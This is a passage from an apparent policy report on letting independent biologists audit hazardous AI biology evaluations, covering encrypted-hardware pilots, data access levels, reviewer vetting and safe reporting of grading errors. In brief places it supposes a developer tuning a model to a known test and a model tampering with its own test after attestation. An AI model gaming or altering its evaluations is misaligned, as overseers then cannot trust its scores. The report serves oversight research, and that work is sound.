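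A developer or evaluator could start by auditing a biology test it no longer needs. There should be candidates, since Cai says models have pretty much saturated many of these tests. Several biologists could check every question, answer and grade inside an enclave and publish the number of errors of each kind. This would give readers a first error rate for a biology test, even if the questions are still too hazardous to release.

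## Pilots of evaluation inside encrypted hardware

Biologists who audit a test inside a research enclave have to read its questions and may remember them. Some developers and evaluators have tried to expose the questions to fewer people by running the test in a hardware enclave, which hides its contents even from the machine's operator. The evaluator loads the questions, the developer loads the model, and neither sees what the other loaded.

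### Why evaluators want secrecy too

Developers guard a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because they are expensive to produce and a thief could misuse them. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue that secrecy is just as important for evaluators and that most proposals for outside testing neglect this.

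They define the problem using sets. P_M is what the model's owner wants to hide, and R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when the sets overlap in both directions:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Both overlaps are likely in a biology evaluation. The evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards to measure its full capabilities, but the developer would rather not share one. The developer also wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits, but anyone who monitors her work can see her questions.

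If the developer sees the questions, its later models may be trained on them, and if it knows the scoring method, it can tune a model to the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that detected the official emissions test from details such as speed and steering wheel position. They suggest the company could not have done this without knowing the test so precisely. An AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place.

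At present, evaluators commonly send their questions through the developer's servers. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep any data, but it isn't clear that evaluators could verify this. Evaluators also have little power to demand better terms, because developers take part voluntarily.

Keeping test methods secret from a developer can make the test less effective, since the developer often knows best how to test its own model. Anthropic said after one early audit that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. That extra time seems reasonable for a safety test whose value depends on its independence.

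### How the hardware keeps both sides' secrets

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the method in a technical report on Google DeepMind's pilot. It works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
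2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it. Someone who opened the machine and copied the memory would get only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes its hash, a kind of checksum. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed statement is called an attestation.
4. The evaluator and the developer each compare the hashes with the ones they expect. Each also sends a random number that must come back in the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one.
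5. If everything matches, they send in the questions and the model through encrypted channels that only this enclave can open.
6. The program runs and sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients. The enclave then shuts down.

A matching hash proves only that the software is the expected version. To know what it does, someone has to read the source code, build the program from it and get the same hash. The two sides can delegate this work, and a single honest person can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch.

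This is simple when both sides can read all the code. For example, two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer could each send their bank balance to a short program that names the richer one and deletes both figures. In an AI evaluation, however, each side's code may contain trade secrets. The proposed solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. The list can include a function that adds two tables of numbers, but not one that opens a network connection.

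Users must still trust that the cloud operator and the chip manufacturer will not collude against them, and that no layer of the software has a serious flaw. Researchers have found flaws in earlier hardware enclaves, including side channels, which leak secrets through clues such as how long a calculation takes.

### Five biology questions in 2024

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for analysing data without seeing it, first tried AI evaluation inside encrypted hardware in 2024, with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the pilot. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, stood in for the institute's confidential data. The enclave used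 an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

Each organisation made a mock version of what it was contributing, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write an evaluation program using the mock versions and submit it with rules about who would receive the results. Once both organisations had read and approved the program, the enclave fetched the real model and questions, ran the program and sent the results to the researcher.

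With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the program and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the computation. The organisations also needed internal permission to take part. The write-up lists the time taken to get this permission as a measure of success but gives no figure.

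Five questions are too few to measure what a model knows, and the write-up reports no score. The pilot showed that a company and a government body could jointly approve a computation and enforce their agreement. However, the evaluator could see the model's internal design. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could also see the evaluation code. Beers and Toner thought that testing the largest models this way would take significant engineering, but that the foundational research problems had been solved. The next pilot suggests that the engineering was harder than they implied.

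### Gemini and the reserved prompts

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the prompts. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100.

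AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, tested the model with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered subjects such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

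AVERI's staff encrypted the AILuminate prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them. The benchmark normally uses a group of AI models as graders, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* In the pilot, everyone who read the answers worked for the evaluator. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google could not see the prompts or the answers.

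This is an advance on 2024, because both sides put in material they wanted to protect. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for the findings, but the report gives no scores, number of prompts or measure of agreement between graders. It also doesn't describe any attempt to break into the system.

The report is frank about three gaps in the protection:

- Google could not run Gemini using only open-source components without a great deal of extra engineering, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or hold it to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
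- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated how Google builds it. They can't rebuild it and get the same hash, however, because the build uses Google's private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

The machine was also in Google's cloud. The method normally depends on the cloud operator having no good reason to help anyone spy on a user, but here the operator was part of the company the evaluators were hiding their prompts from. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but the evaluators had to trust it more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" in the technical report implies. Using another company's cloud and an outside attestation service would be more convincing, although Google would then have to put its weights on a rival's machines.

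An evaluator would also want to know that the model in the enclave is the one the public uses. The report describes hashes of the software but no such check on the weights. Beers and Toner mention that future systems could protect against a developer swapping an audited model for an unaudited one.

The largest models need many chips working together, which neither pilot attempted. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could then reveal something about the model. Encryption itself should slow the computation by less than 5 per cent, though this figure comes from Nvidia, not the pilots. Trask, Messing and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

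In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study ways to run evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, and that the work will inform voluntary standards. The announcement contains no results or timetable, and it is unclear whether the partners have published anything since. Medical researchers already have a working service. It tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code, according to Mitchell's *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (2026).

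### A valid attestation for a wrong score

Suppose an evaluator runs a biology test of 200 questions in a hardware enclave, and the only output is the score. The model answers 120 questions correctly, so it deserves 60 per cent. But the answer key is wrong on 20 questions, and the model gave the right answer to 12 of them. If none of its mistakes happens to match the key, the program counts 108 correct answers:

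108 / 200 = 54%

The attestation is valid and the approved program ran. If the program also recorded hashes of the model and the questions, both sides can confirm that it used the right ones. But nobody can tell that the score is six points too low, and repeating the test would only reproduce the error.

People found faults of this kind in coding and mathematics tests by reading the questions and answers. A design that releases only a score prevents this check and also hides refusals, cheating and faulty test set-ups. The arrangement with AVERI is better because AVERI's staff could notice an odd prompt or a strange answer. But a developer that suspects a mistake still can't look for it, as with SecureBio's private tests.

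Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues criticise a different kind of claim in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, but their example shows a limit of attestation. Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, and released neither the code nor the logs. A hardware enclave could perhaps have proved that the run took place as described, but not whether the agents wrote the code themselves or copied one of the many student operating systems on the internet. Somebody would have to examine the code or the logs to find that out.

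In response to the objection about scrutiny, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that evaluators could be more open about tests on less sensitive subjects. Accreditation might keep out incompetent evaluators, but competent ones also write faulty answer keys. More openness on other subjects would not help with biological weapons, where they would presumably want the most secrecy.

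Trask, Messing and colleagues also speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the hash would no longer match. This is doubtful for the system they describe, which computes the hashes while the software loads. They warn that an administrator who could log in might change the code after the chip had signed the hashes, and a model that found a similar way in might do the same.

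### How people could read the transcripts afterwards

The two sides agree on what the enclave will output, which could include complete transcripts for people to read. They have to agree before the test, because in both designs the enclave shuts down once it has sent the results. In the 2024 pilot, it also deleted everything left inside.

The program could encrypt the transcripts, questions and answer key so that only the custodian of a research enclave can open them. The chip could sign a hash of the package, which would let reviewers confirm that they had the records from that run. Biologists would read the material in the enclave. If they found the 20 wrong answers in the example, they could correct the key and rerun the scoring program on the same transcripts. The evaluator could publish both scores, 54 and 60 per cent, without releasing any of the questions.

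The program could also limit how much each person reads by picking 30 answers at random and adding any on which two automated graders disagreed. Both sides would approve the selection method beforehand, so neither could steer reviewers away from awkward answers. Reviewers would miss some errors this way, particularly if both graders used the same faulty answer key, so the random sample should not be too small.

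The people who read the questions and check the grades should work for neither the developer nor the evaluator. If the developer's biologists do it, the questions are no longer secret from the developer, and if only the evaluator's staff do it, the grades get no independent check. Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary who sees the whole evaluation and tells each side only what it needs to know. They expect developers to dislike giving up that much control. Transcripts may reveal how a model reasons or how its safeguards work, and a developer can block their release by not approving the program. Beers and Toner note that model owners have been able to refuse any research question in OpenMined's deployments so far, and suggest that legislation could require them to cooperate with important research.

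Neither pilot tried this combination. A question-and-answer test would be the easiest to try first, because a hardware enclave has to restrict outgoing connections, which would interfere with tests that require a model to search the internet or order materials.

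## How the five controls fit transcripts, grading materials and code

Biologists checking a test's transcripts would probably read them in a research enclave, whether the test ran in encrypted hardware or on a developer's ordinary servers. But statistical agencies designed enclaves for records about people and firms. The closest proposal for hazardous biology is the system of Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues.

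### Five levels for pathogen data

The levels sort data by what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access | Research enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open | No |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs | No |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics infect new species and survive | Accredited users | No |
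| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and evade immunity | Approval of each use | Yes |
| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Advance screening as well | Yes |

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at level 0 and would restrict only newly created data. They rely on early evidence that a model trained without certain viral data does worse on tasks about those viruses. When some members of the group later trained one such model, Evo 2, on the kind of data it lacked, its predictions improved.

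The proposal maps the enclave for levels 3 and 4 onto the Five Safes. The enclave would store only the variables a project needs, and preferably figures calculated from a genetic sequence instead of the sequence itself. Researchers would work on isolated machines and could not take out models trained on the most hazardous data. They would prove their identity in more than one way, and agreements would limit them to projects in the public interest. Output checkers could look for dangerous sequences, usable protocols and advice on improving a pathogen, as well as for identifiable patients.

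Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples of data types preliminary. They assume that a model's abilities stay close to the data it was trained on, and say the levels would need revision if models learned to predict a virus's behaviour from sequences alone. They also warn that enclaves are expensive to run, especially those with enough computing power to train AI models.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical about sorting data. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points will give a model a risky ability, so a custodian would have to withhold large amounts of useful data. This objection is weaker for evaluation materials, because a specialist can read a protocol and ask what a person could do with it, without having to predict what a neural network would learn.

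In another respect, pathogen data suit an enclave better than answer keys do. The data are dangerous mainly in bulk, because a model needs a great many measurements to learn from, so an enclave that stops people copying the files prevents most of the harm. Blocking copying protects an answer key less well, because a single remembered sentence can do harm.

### Data that nobody can make safe

An economist can compute the same averages after factories' names are removed from the data, but a biologist may be unable to judge whether a model's protocol would work if a hazardous step has been deleted.

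For checks that don't involve the answer key, the custodian can withhold the text altogether, as OpenSAFELY does with patient records. A file listing each refusal, grade and grader would let a reviewer see whether refusals counted as failures.

Partial redaction might help with other checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), guidance from an association of AI developers, suggests hiding the name of the virus when a developer publishes an example question. A reviewer could sometimes grade answers from the same redacted version, because the right answer to a question about a general technique may be the same for many viruses. She would be guessing if the answer depends on the virus, so the custodian could give her the redacted version first and reveal the name only when she reports that she can't grade without it. However, an expert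 might work out the name from the rest of the text.

Redaction is also unreliable in long transcripts. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019) warns that removing personal details may fail when they appear unexpectedly in free text. Hazardous details are harder to find than names, because software can search for a name on a list, but the dangerous part of a transcript may be an ordinary-looking number.

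Arenas and colleagues propose five security tiers for research and assign a tier to each "work package", meaning the data together with the planned analysis and the expected results. In their example, anyone may read a set of public social media posts, but a list of people whose posts suggest an undiagnosed neurological condition would need much stronger protection.

Something similar could happen in a review of a biology evaluation. A hundred failed protocols may be fairly harmless because they don't work. A reviewer's notes on what was wrong with each and how to fix it could be more dangerous than anything the model wrote. The custodian should therefore protect those notes at least as strictly as the transcripts, and reconsider the security tier if a reviewer moves from counting refusals to correcting answers.

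### When the reader is the leak

If the hazardous content has to stay in the data, the custodian depends more on the people who read it. A reader can leak a passage unintentionally, by mentioning it to a colleague or by using it in her own laboratory a year later after forgetting where she learned it. The enclave's log would show only that she opened a file she had permission to open, and she could still remember the passage after the custodian closed her account.

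How much harm this does depends on what the reviewer already knew. A virologist who checks a question about a technique she uses every week probably learns nothing from the answer. She learns more from a transcript that combines several specialities, or one in which the model has found something new. Custodians could reduce the risk by giving reviewers questions from their own fields, although a long protocol may need a reviewer who understands all of it.

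Vetting also has to deal with dishonest readers. Arenas and colleagues describe a tiered scheme in which break-ins by outsiders become a serious concern at the second-highest tier, and infiltration of the project team becomes one at the highest. They advise reconsidering a project if anyone thinks its data may belong in the highest tier, and the most dangerous biology transcripts probably would. The courses and tests that British researchers take show that someone is competent and knows the rules, but they are not designed to detect an infiltrator. The American background investigation is closer to what these transcripts need.

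*Know your scientist*, a proposal for controlling access to biological AI tools, would have researchers apply through their own institutions, which would confirm their identity and role and vouch for their planned work. The tool's host would keep a list of trusted institutions. Small companies without ethics or biosafety committees might need an established institution to sponsor them. An employer may know things about an applicant that a distant custodian can't find out, but at UK Biobank, institutional agreements did not stop people from using colleagues' accounts.

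According to The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also run trusted access programmes that vet users before giving them advanced capabilities. A custodian could recruit reviewers from these users, who have already passed one check. But if it recruited only from them, the developer would in effect choose its own reviewers.

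Avoiding all ties to developers could be difficult, because few people know enough about both hazardous biology and AI testing, and developers support much of the work in this area. For example, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government announcement carried in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. The companies' share consists of computing and model credits, access to models and technical support. The lab will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines, and nobody has proposed it as a reviewer of evaluations. Still, its staff will have the kind of expertise a custodian needs, and they might be asked to judge tests from the two companies that provide up to two-thirds of the lab's initial backing.

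If a custodian excluded everyone with a connection to any developer, the remaining reviewers might not be able to do the job. A more realistic policy would be to exclude only people who worked on the evaluation or currently receive money from the developer under review, and to publish the reviewers' other connections. A specialist with ties to one company could then review another company's tests, preferably alongside someone with no stake in either.

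### What screens and logs can do

The settings of an ordinary enclave would need little change to hold evaluation materials. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists encrypted file transfers, on-site security and audit trails that record who connected to a server and what they did. These measures make it hard to take a whole set of transcripts, but a reader could still easily remember a passage.

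Bloomfield and colleagues discuss several further tools, some of which would work better than others here:

- A limit on how much a user can open in a given time would suit reviewers, who read slowly. It would also slow down anyone photographing the screen.
- Software can recognise a user by the way she types and moves the cursor, which might have exposed the borrowed accounts at UK Biobank. It needs months of records for each user, however, and a reviewer may only be there for two weeks.
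- Decoys are false records that reveal a leak when somebody uses them. A decoy transcript could contain a plausible step that would never work, and a different one for each reader could identify a leak even if the reader had passed the step on from memory.

Because the reviewer's job is to find steps that don't work, she would report a decoy as an error, and the custodian would have to remove it from her results. The custodian could at least use her report as evidence that she was reading carefully.

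Encrypted hardware does not stop reviewers from remembering what they read either. Bloomfield and colleagues consider keeping data hidden while researchers work with it an unsolved problem, and think it may be impossible. It is clearly impossible when a reviewer has to read a sentence to judge it.

The logs create a version of the mutual privacy problem that Bucknall and colleagues describe. A log of the files a reviewer opened would reassure the developer that the reviewer was following the rules, but it would also reveal which error she suspected before she had finished checking. The custodian should keep the detailed log and tell the developer only about breaches.

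Very strict settings can weaken security. Arenas and colleagues argue that treating data as more sensitive than they are encourages well-meaning researchers to take shortcuts. A reviewer who has to travel to a locked room to read harmless scoring code may start keeping notes at home, and she may keep doing so when she moves on to the transcripts.

### Permission to look for mistakes

The Biosecurity Data Levels would give access to researchers who want to put pathogen data to good use, but a reviewer of an AI evaluation may want to show that the developer's safety claim is wrong. The rules for approving projects have to allow that purpose.

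Developers' policies have not always required such checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 50 per cent for third-party replication, because the company promised to publish key evaluation materials but did not require outsiders to replicate the results. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

*BioDisclose* (2026), a test of whether models give away dangerous biomedical information under pressure, comes closer to what a reviewer would need. Its creators will not publish the complete high-risk prompts or the most severe responses, but may share them for auditing, replication or defensive research. Applicants have to explain their purpose and how they will handle the data, and may receive only the smallest set of items they need. The creators decide who qualifies, and the policy does not promise access to anyone.

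Approval rules can also accidentally give a developer a veto. In the scheme Arenas and colleagues describe, the researcher, the data supplier and, for more sensitive work, an independent referee have to agree on a security tier. If they can't, the highest tier anyone proposed applies, or the supplier may withdraw its data. The right to withdraw is reasonable for a hospital lending patient records, but a developer could use it to end a review it expected to go badly. A developer should therefore have to commit its materials before it knows who will check them or what the reviewers will look for.

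The National Academies describe two ways of approving research on human genomes, which a custodian might combine. At dbGaP, a repository run by the US National Institutes of Health, a committee of federal employees reviewed every request, including repeat requests from the same person. The All of Us programme relies more on the user's credentials. The user's institution signs a contract, and the user takes courses and passes an examination. After that, the user can start a new study by opening a workspace and posting a public description of the study.

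The second method would let a reviewer follow a suspicion from one part of an evaluation to another without applying again. It would be too permissive for the most hazardous transcripts but would work for scores, code and records of refusals, so specific approval could be reserved for transcript text. Bloomfield and colleagues also want researchers to have a guaranteed deadline for access decisions and a right to appeal to someone neutral. Both would help a reviewer whose findings are of little use after the model's release.

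An emergency would test any such process. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, discusses the proposal to lift restrictions on pathogen data during an outbreak. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to decide before anyone knew that the new coronavirus would cause a pandemic. The post supports the data levels but points out that open data may matter most when the case for restricting them is strongest. A custodian of evaluations could face a similar decision if somebody reported a serious flaw in a safety test days before a model's release, which is another reason to approve reviewers before testing begins.

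### Conclusions that can leave and excerpts that cannot

Outputs fit the enclave model better than the data do. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the fact that an answer key was wrong on 14 of 200 questions, but might learn a great deal from one of the corrections. Bloomfield and colleagues likewise suggest releasing only statistics from their enclaves, or specialist-checked, non-actionable summaries of dangerous protocols.

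Some conclusions are hazardous to publish even without an excerpt. The Frontier Model Forum advises against publishing a general finding if it confirms a new biological threat or points to a model with a weakness that attackers could exploit. For example, a reviewer might discover that a model is very good at one kind of task and scored badly only because the grader was faulty. Publishing this would correct the safety claim but also tell attackers which model to use.

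The Forum suggests that information about such weaknesses could circulate more widely once the developer has fixed them, or after a set period such as 12 months. A set period is better, because a developer could otherwise delay the wider release of an embarrassing finding by delaying the repair. It is harder for a reviewer to word a finding so that readers can use it safely, but the checker at least has to judge only a sentence instead of a whole transcript.

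### Four kinds of material compared

An AI developer's files would need different controls even if they all came from one test.

| Material | Main hazard | What an outsider must see | Controls that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | A correct dangerous step; a method of getting past the model's safeguards | The full answer and tool calls for the questions she is judging | Strict vetting, few readers for each item, release of conclusions only; screens prevent bulk copying |
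| Rubrics and answer keys | Correct answers gathered in one place; contamination of later models | The question, the key and the reason for each mark | The same as for transcripts, with each reader seeing only part of the key |
| Code | Usually little in the scoring program; elicitation code may show how to get dangerous help | The whole program, and a way to run it on the real grades | An ordinary enclave, with confidential values in a separate file |
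| Trial participants' data | Identification of participants; dangerous plans in their written work | Scores, study group and relevant background; written work if the grading is in dispute | Removal of names, isolated machines and ordinary output checks for the figures; transcript controls for the written work |

Answer keys may be more dangerous per page than transcripts, because they show which steps are right. A transcript mixes right and wrong steps, and an untrained reader may not be able to tell them apart.

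Scoring code is probably the easiest material to share. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) distinguish between a model's code, training data and weights, and say the code alone may be enough for someone assessing the developer's contribution. Similarly, a reviewer can check how a program combines grades without seeing any biological content. Elicitation prompts and tools need more care. The Frontier Model Forum would share details of these only within trusted networks, though it reports that many experts want them made public.

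People in an uplift trial may spend hours writing plans for a dangerous task with a model's help, so their data can include those plans as well as their scores. The Forum recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private. A custodian could let a statistician analyse the scores under ordinary rules and restrict the plans to the few people who need to check the grading.

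### The danger of one large collection

An enclave might make theft easier by gathering hazardous material in one place. Thieves now have to find out which companies hold dangerous transcripts, and where. An enclave would give them a single target, and its custodian would have to announce that it exists so that reviewers could apply. Arenas and colleagues assume that attackers will know what a research institution holds and how the institution protects it, because public research can't depend on keeping this secret.

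The main reply is that the developer already has the transcripts and answer keys on its own servers, so an enclave on its premises would give more people access without creating another copy. Reed and colleagues also note that several developers share many details of their evaluations with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes.

This reply has two limits. First, a company may already withhold the material from most of its own staff, so outside reviewers would add to a small group. Under the Anthropic policy mentioned above, for example, employees with regular clearance received summaries of the company's capability reports without the most sensitive information. Second, the reply does not address the risk that one custodian collecting tests from several developers would hold a larger store than any one developer has now.

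The custodian can reduce the danger by dividing the material. Arenas and colleagues create a separate environment for each work package and delete its datasets when the project ends, which leaves no permanent library to steal. Hazardous research materials have also been divided by risk. Carter and Butchello describe a study in *Science* that examined whether biological AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, arranged tiered access to the study's data and tools because some of them could help a person evade the screening.

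Access to an evaluation could be split by item. Suppose that ten reviewers have to check 200 hazardous questions. If everyone reads everything, any one of them could leak all 200. If two people check each question and share the work equally, each person reads only 40. Suppose also that each reader has a 1 in 100 chance of leaking any question she reads, independently of the others. The chance that a particular question leaks is then

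with ten readers: 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096

with two readers: 1 − 0.99^2 ≈ 0.020

Splitting the questions so that two readers see each one, instead of all ten, cuts the risk to each question from nearly 10 per cent to 2 per cent. However, two readers will miss errors that ten would have caught, and neither may notice a fault that runs through the whole test, such as a grader who always marks one technique as wrong. Someone could look for such patterns in the table of grades, which all ten readers could see safely.

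Before any of this, someone has to read all the questions and decide which are hazardous. The developer's or evaluator's own staff have already read them, so giving them the job would add no readers. But they could also label an embarrassing question as too dangerous to show. To guard against this, the custodian could pick a few of the withheld questions at random and have one outside specialist check the labels.

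## Reporting findings without releasing hazardous text

A reviewer who discovers that a grader has rejected good answers still has to get this finding out of the enclave. An ordinary output checker might clear a sentence that supplies the missing step of a weapons protocol, because the sentence doesn't identify anyone. For a biology evaluation, the checker has to ask what the output would enable a reader to do that they couldn't do before.

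Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) wrote *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* for research at RAND, an American policy institute. It defines an "information hazard of concern" as information that someone could misuse, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. A checker could use this definition. A usable laboratory step would meet it, but a remark that a model knows a lot of virology would not.

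Removing the name and address may make a patient's record harmless, but a hazardous instruction still works when reworded. The checker also needs to know what is already public, including what the same reviewer has released before, because two notes that are harmless separately may together complete a protocol. A custodian can correct a mistaken refusal later, but nobody can undo a mistaken release. That is a good reason for caution with text, though equal caution about every count would leave reviewers with nothing to report.

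### From a verdict to an excerpt

A reviewer can usually report the same fault in several ways, some much safer than others. The examples in this table are invented.

| Output | Example | What it might give away | Who should clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The test does not support the developer's safety claim" | Rarely anything, unless it shows that a model is more dangerous than people thought | One biosecurity specialist |
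| Error count | "24 of 300 grades were wrong" | Very little, if it covers the whole test | One specialist |
| Corrected score | "34 per cent, not 30" | The model's general level of ability | One specialist, who compares it with earlier releases |
| Category of error | "The grader rejected correct answers in other units" | Possibly a hint about which answers were right | One specialist |
| Paraphrase | "The key accepts one method for this step, but another also works" | The hazardous content itself, in other words | Two specialists |
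| Excerpt | A sentence from a transcript or answer key | Everything in it | Two specialists, who normally refuse |

The order is only a guide, because a corrected score for one dangerous task could help an attacker more than an excerpt about labelling test tubes.

Readers can learn a good deal from a verdict alone if it assesses the evidence separately from the conclusion. In its updated review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR rated the reasoning behind five claims and stated whether it agreed with each. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind three, but agreed with four of the claims and was uncertain about the other. METR also described the survey error exactly, since saying that one of 16 employees never directly answered the question revealed nothing sensitive.

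An excerpt can sometimes leave the enclave in redacted form. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which labels replace the hazardous parts of a model's answer. One label replaces four protocol steps, about 600 words. The example also gives the question's difficulty rank. Such an excerpt shows what kind of task the model faced and how detailed its answer was, but it isn't enough to prove an error in the grading.

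A finding that is safe for the public may still be unsuitable to share with the developer. If an outside reviewer found a mistake in the solutions that SecureBio keeps from developers, telling a developer which question it affected would weaken the test.

### An invented re-grading of 300 transcripts

Suppose a reviewer draws 300 transcripts at random from a much larger biology test. The original grader passed 90 of them. The reviewer regrades all 300 without seeing the original grades, and fails 6 that the original grader passed and passes 18 that the original grader failed.

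| | Reviewer: pass | Reviewer: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original grader: pass | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Original grader: fail | 18 | 192 | 210 |
| Total | 102 | 198 | 300 |

The pass rate rises from 90/300 (30 per cent) to 102/300 (34 per cent). The two graders disagree on 24 transcripts (8 per cent).

Two graders would agree on some transcripts even if they graded at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Here the original grader passed 30 per cent and the reviewer 34 per cent, so:

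observed agreement = (84 + 192) / 300 = 0.92

agreement by chance = (0.30 × 0.34) + (0.70 × 0.66) = 0.564

kappa = (0.92 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564) ≈ 0.82

A kappa above 0.8 does not show which way the grading errors went, although statisticians often describe it as very strong agreement and a developer could quote it as evidence that the grading was sound. If the reviewer's grades are right, the original grader failed 18 of the 102 answers that deserved to pass (18 per cent) but passed only 6 of the 198 that deserved to fail (3 per cent), so the model looked safer than it was. A report should therefore give all four numbers in the middle of the table, none of which contains any biology.

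Sampling error affects the correction too. With 95 per cent confidence, the score on the whole test is between about 1 and 7 points too low. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out. If this developer had called any score below a third reassuring, the corrected score of 34 per cent would miss that threshold, but by too little to be conclusive.

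The reviewer may also be wrong about some of the 24 disputed transcripts. A second specialist could grade only those, again without seeing the earlier grades. This would expose one more person to 24 hazardous texts instead of 300, but it would miss any transcripts that both earlier graders got wrong.

### When a number is hazardous

Suppose the reviewer's report gives the overall result, 102 passes out of 300. An appendix then leaves out the 50 transcripts about one stage of the work, because the questions were unusual, and reports 57 passes out of the other 250. A reader can subtract:

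(102 − 57) / (300 − 250) = 45 / 50 = 90%

The model looks mediocre overall but is very good at that one stage. An attacker now knows which part of the work to use it for, and could find people to do the rest.

The same subtraction exposes a patient in two overlapping tables, but a minimum cell size would not prevent it here. The cell contains 50 transcripts, and a larger cell would only make the figure more reliable. A table showing how often each style of prompt got past the model's safeguards would be risky for the same reason.

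The custodian could allow scores to be broken down by categories that do not correspond to stages of making a weapon, such as question format or grader. It could keep scores by stage inside the enclave or give them to a government body. If the developer has already published scores by stage, a correction reveals only the difference, so the checker should judge each number by what it adds to the information already public.

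### What a clean sample proves

When a reviewer finds no errors, readers need to know how high the error rate could still be. Suppose she checks 59 transcripts at random and every grade is right. If the grader were wrong 1 time in 20, the chance of drawing 59 correct grades would be only 0.95^59, or about 0.05. She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number checked gives the approximate limit, so 300 correctly graded transcripts would lower it to about 1 per cent.

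That sentence is safe to release but easy to misread. In a test with 2,000 transcripts, an error rate just below 5 per cent still allows nearly 100 wrong grades, and all of them could be in the most important stage. To rule that out, she would have to draw 59 transcripts from that stage alone.

The sample must also be random. If the custodian removed the most hazardous transcripts before drawing it, the limit applies only to the rest. Finally, the calculation assumes that she would recognise a wrong grade. If she shares the original grader's misconception, she will miss the errors it caused.

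### What journals did with sensitive papers

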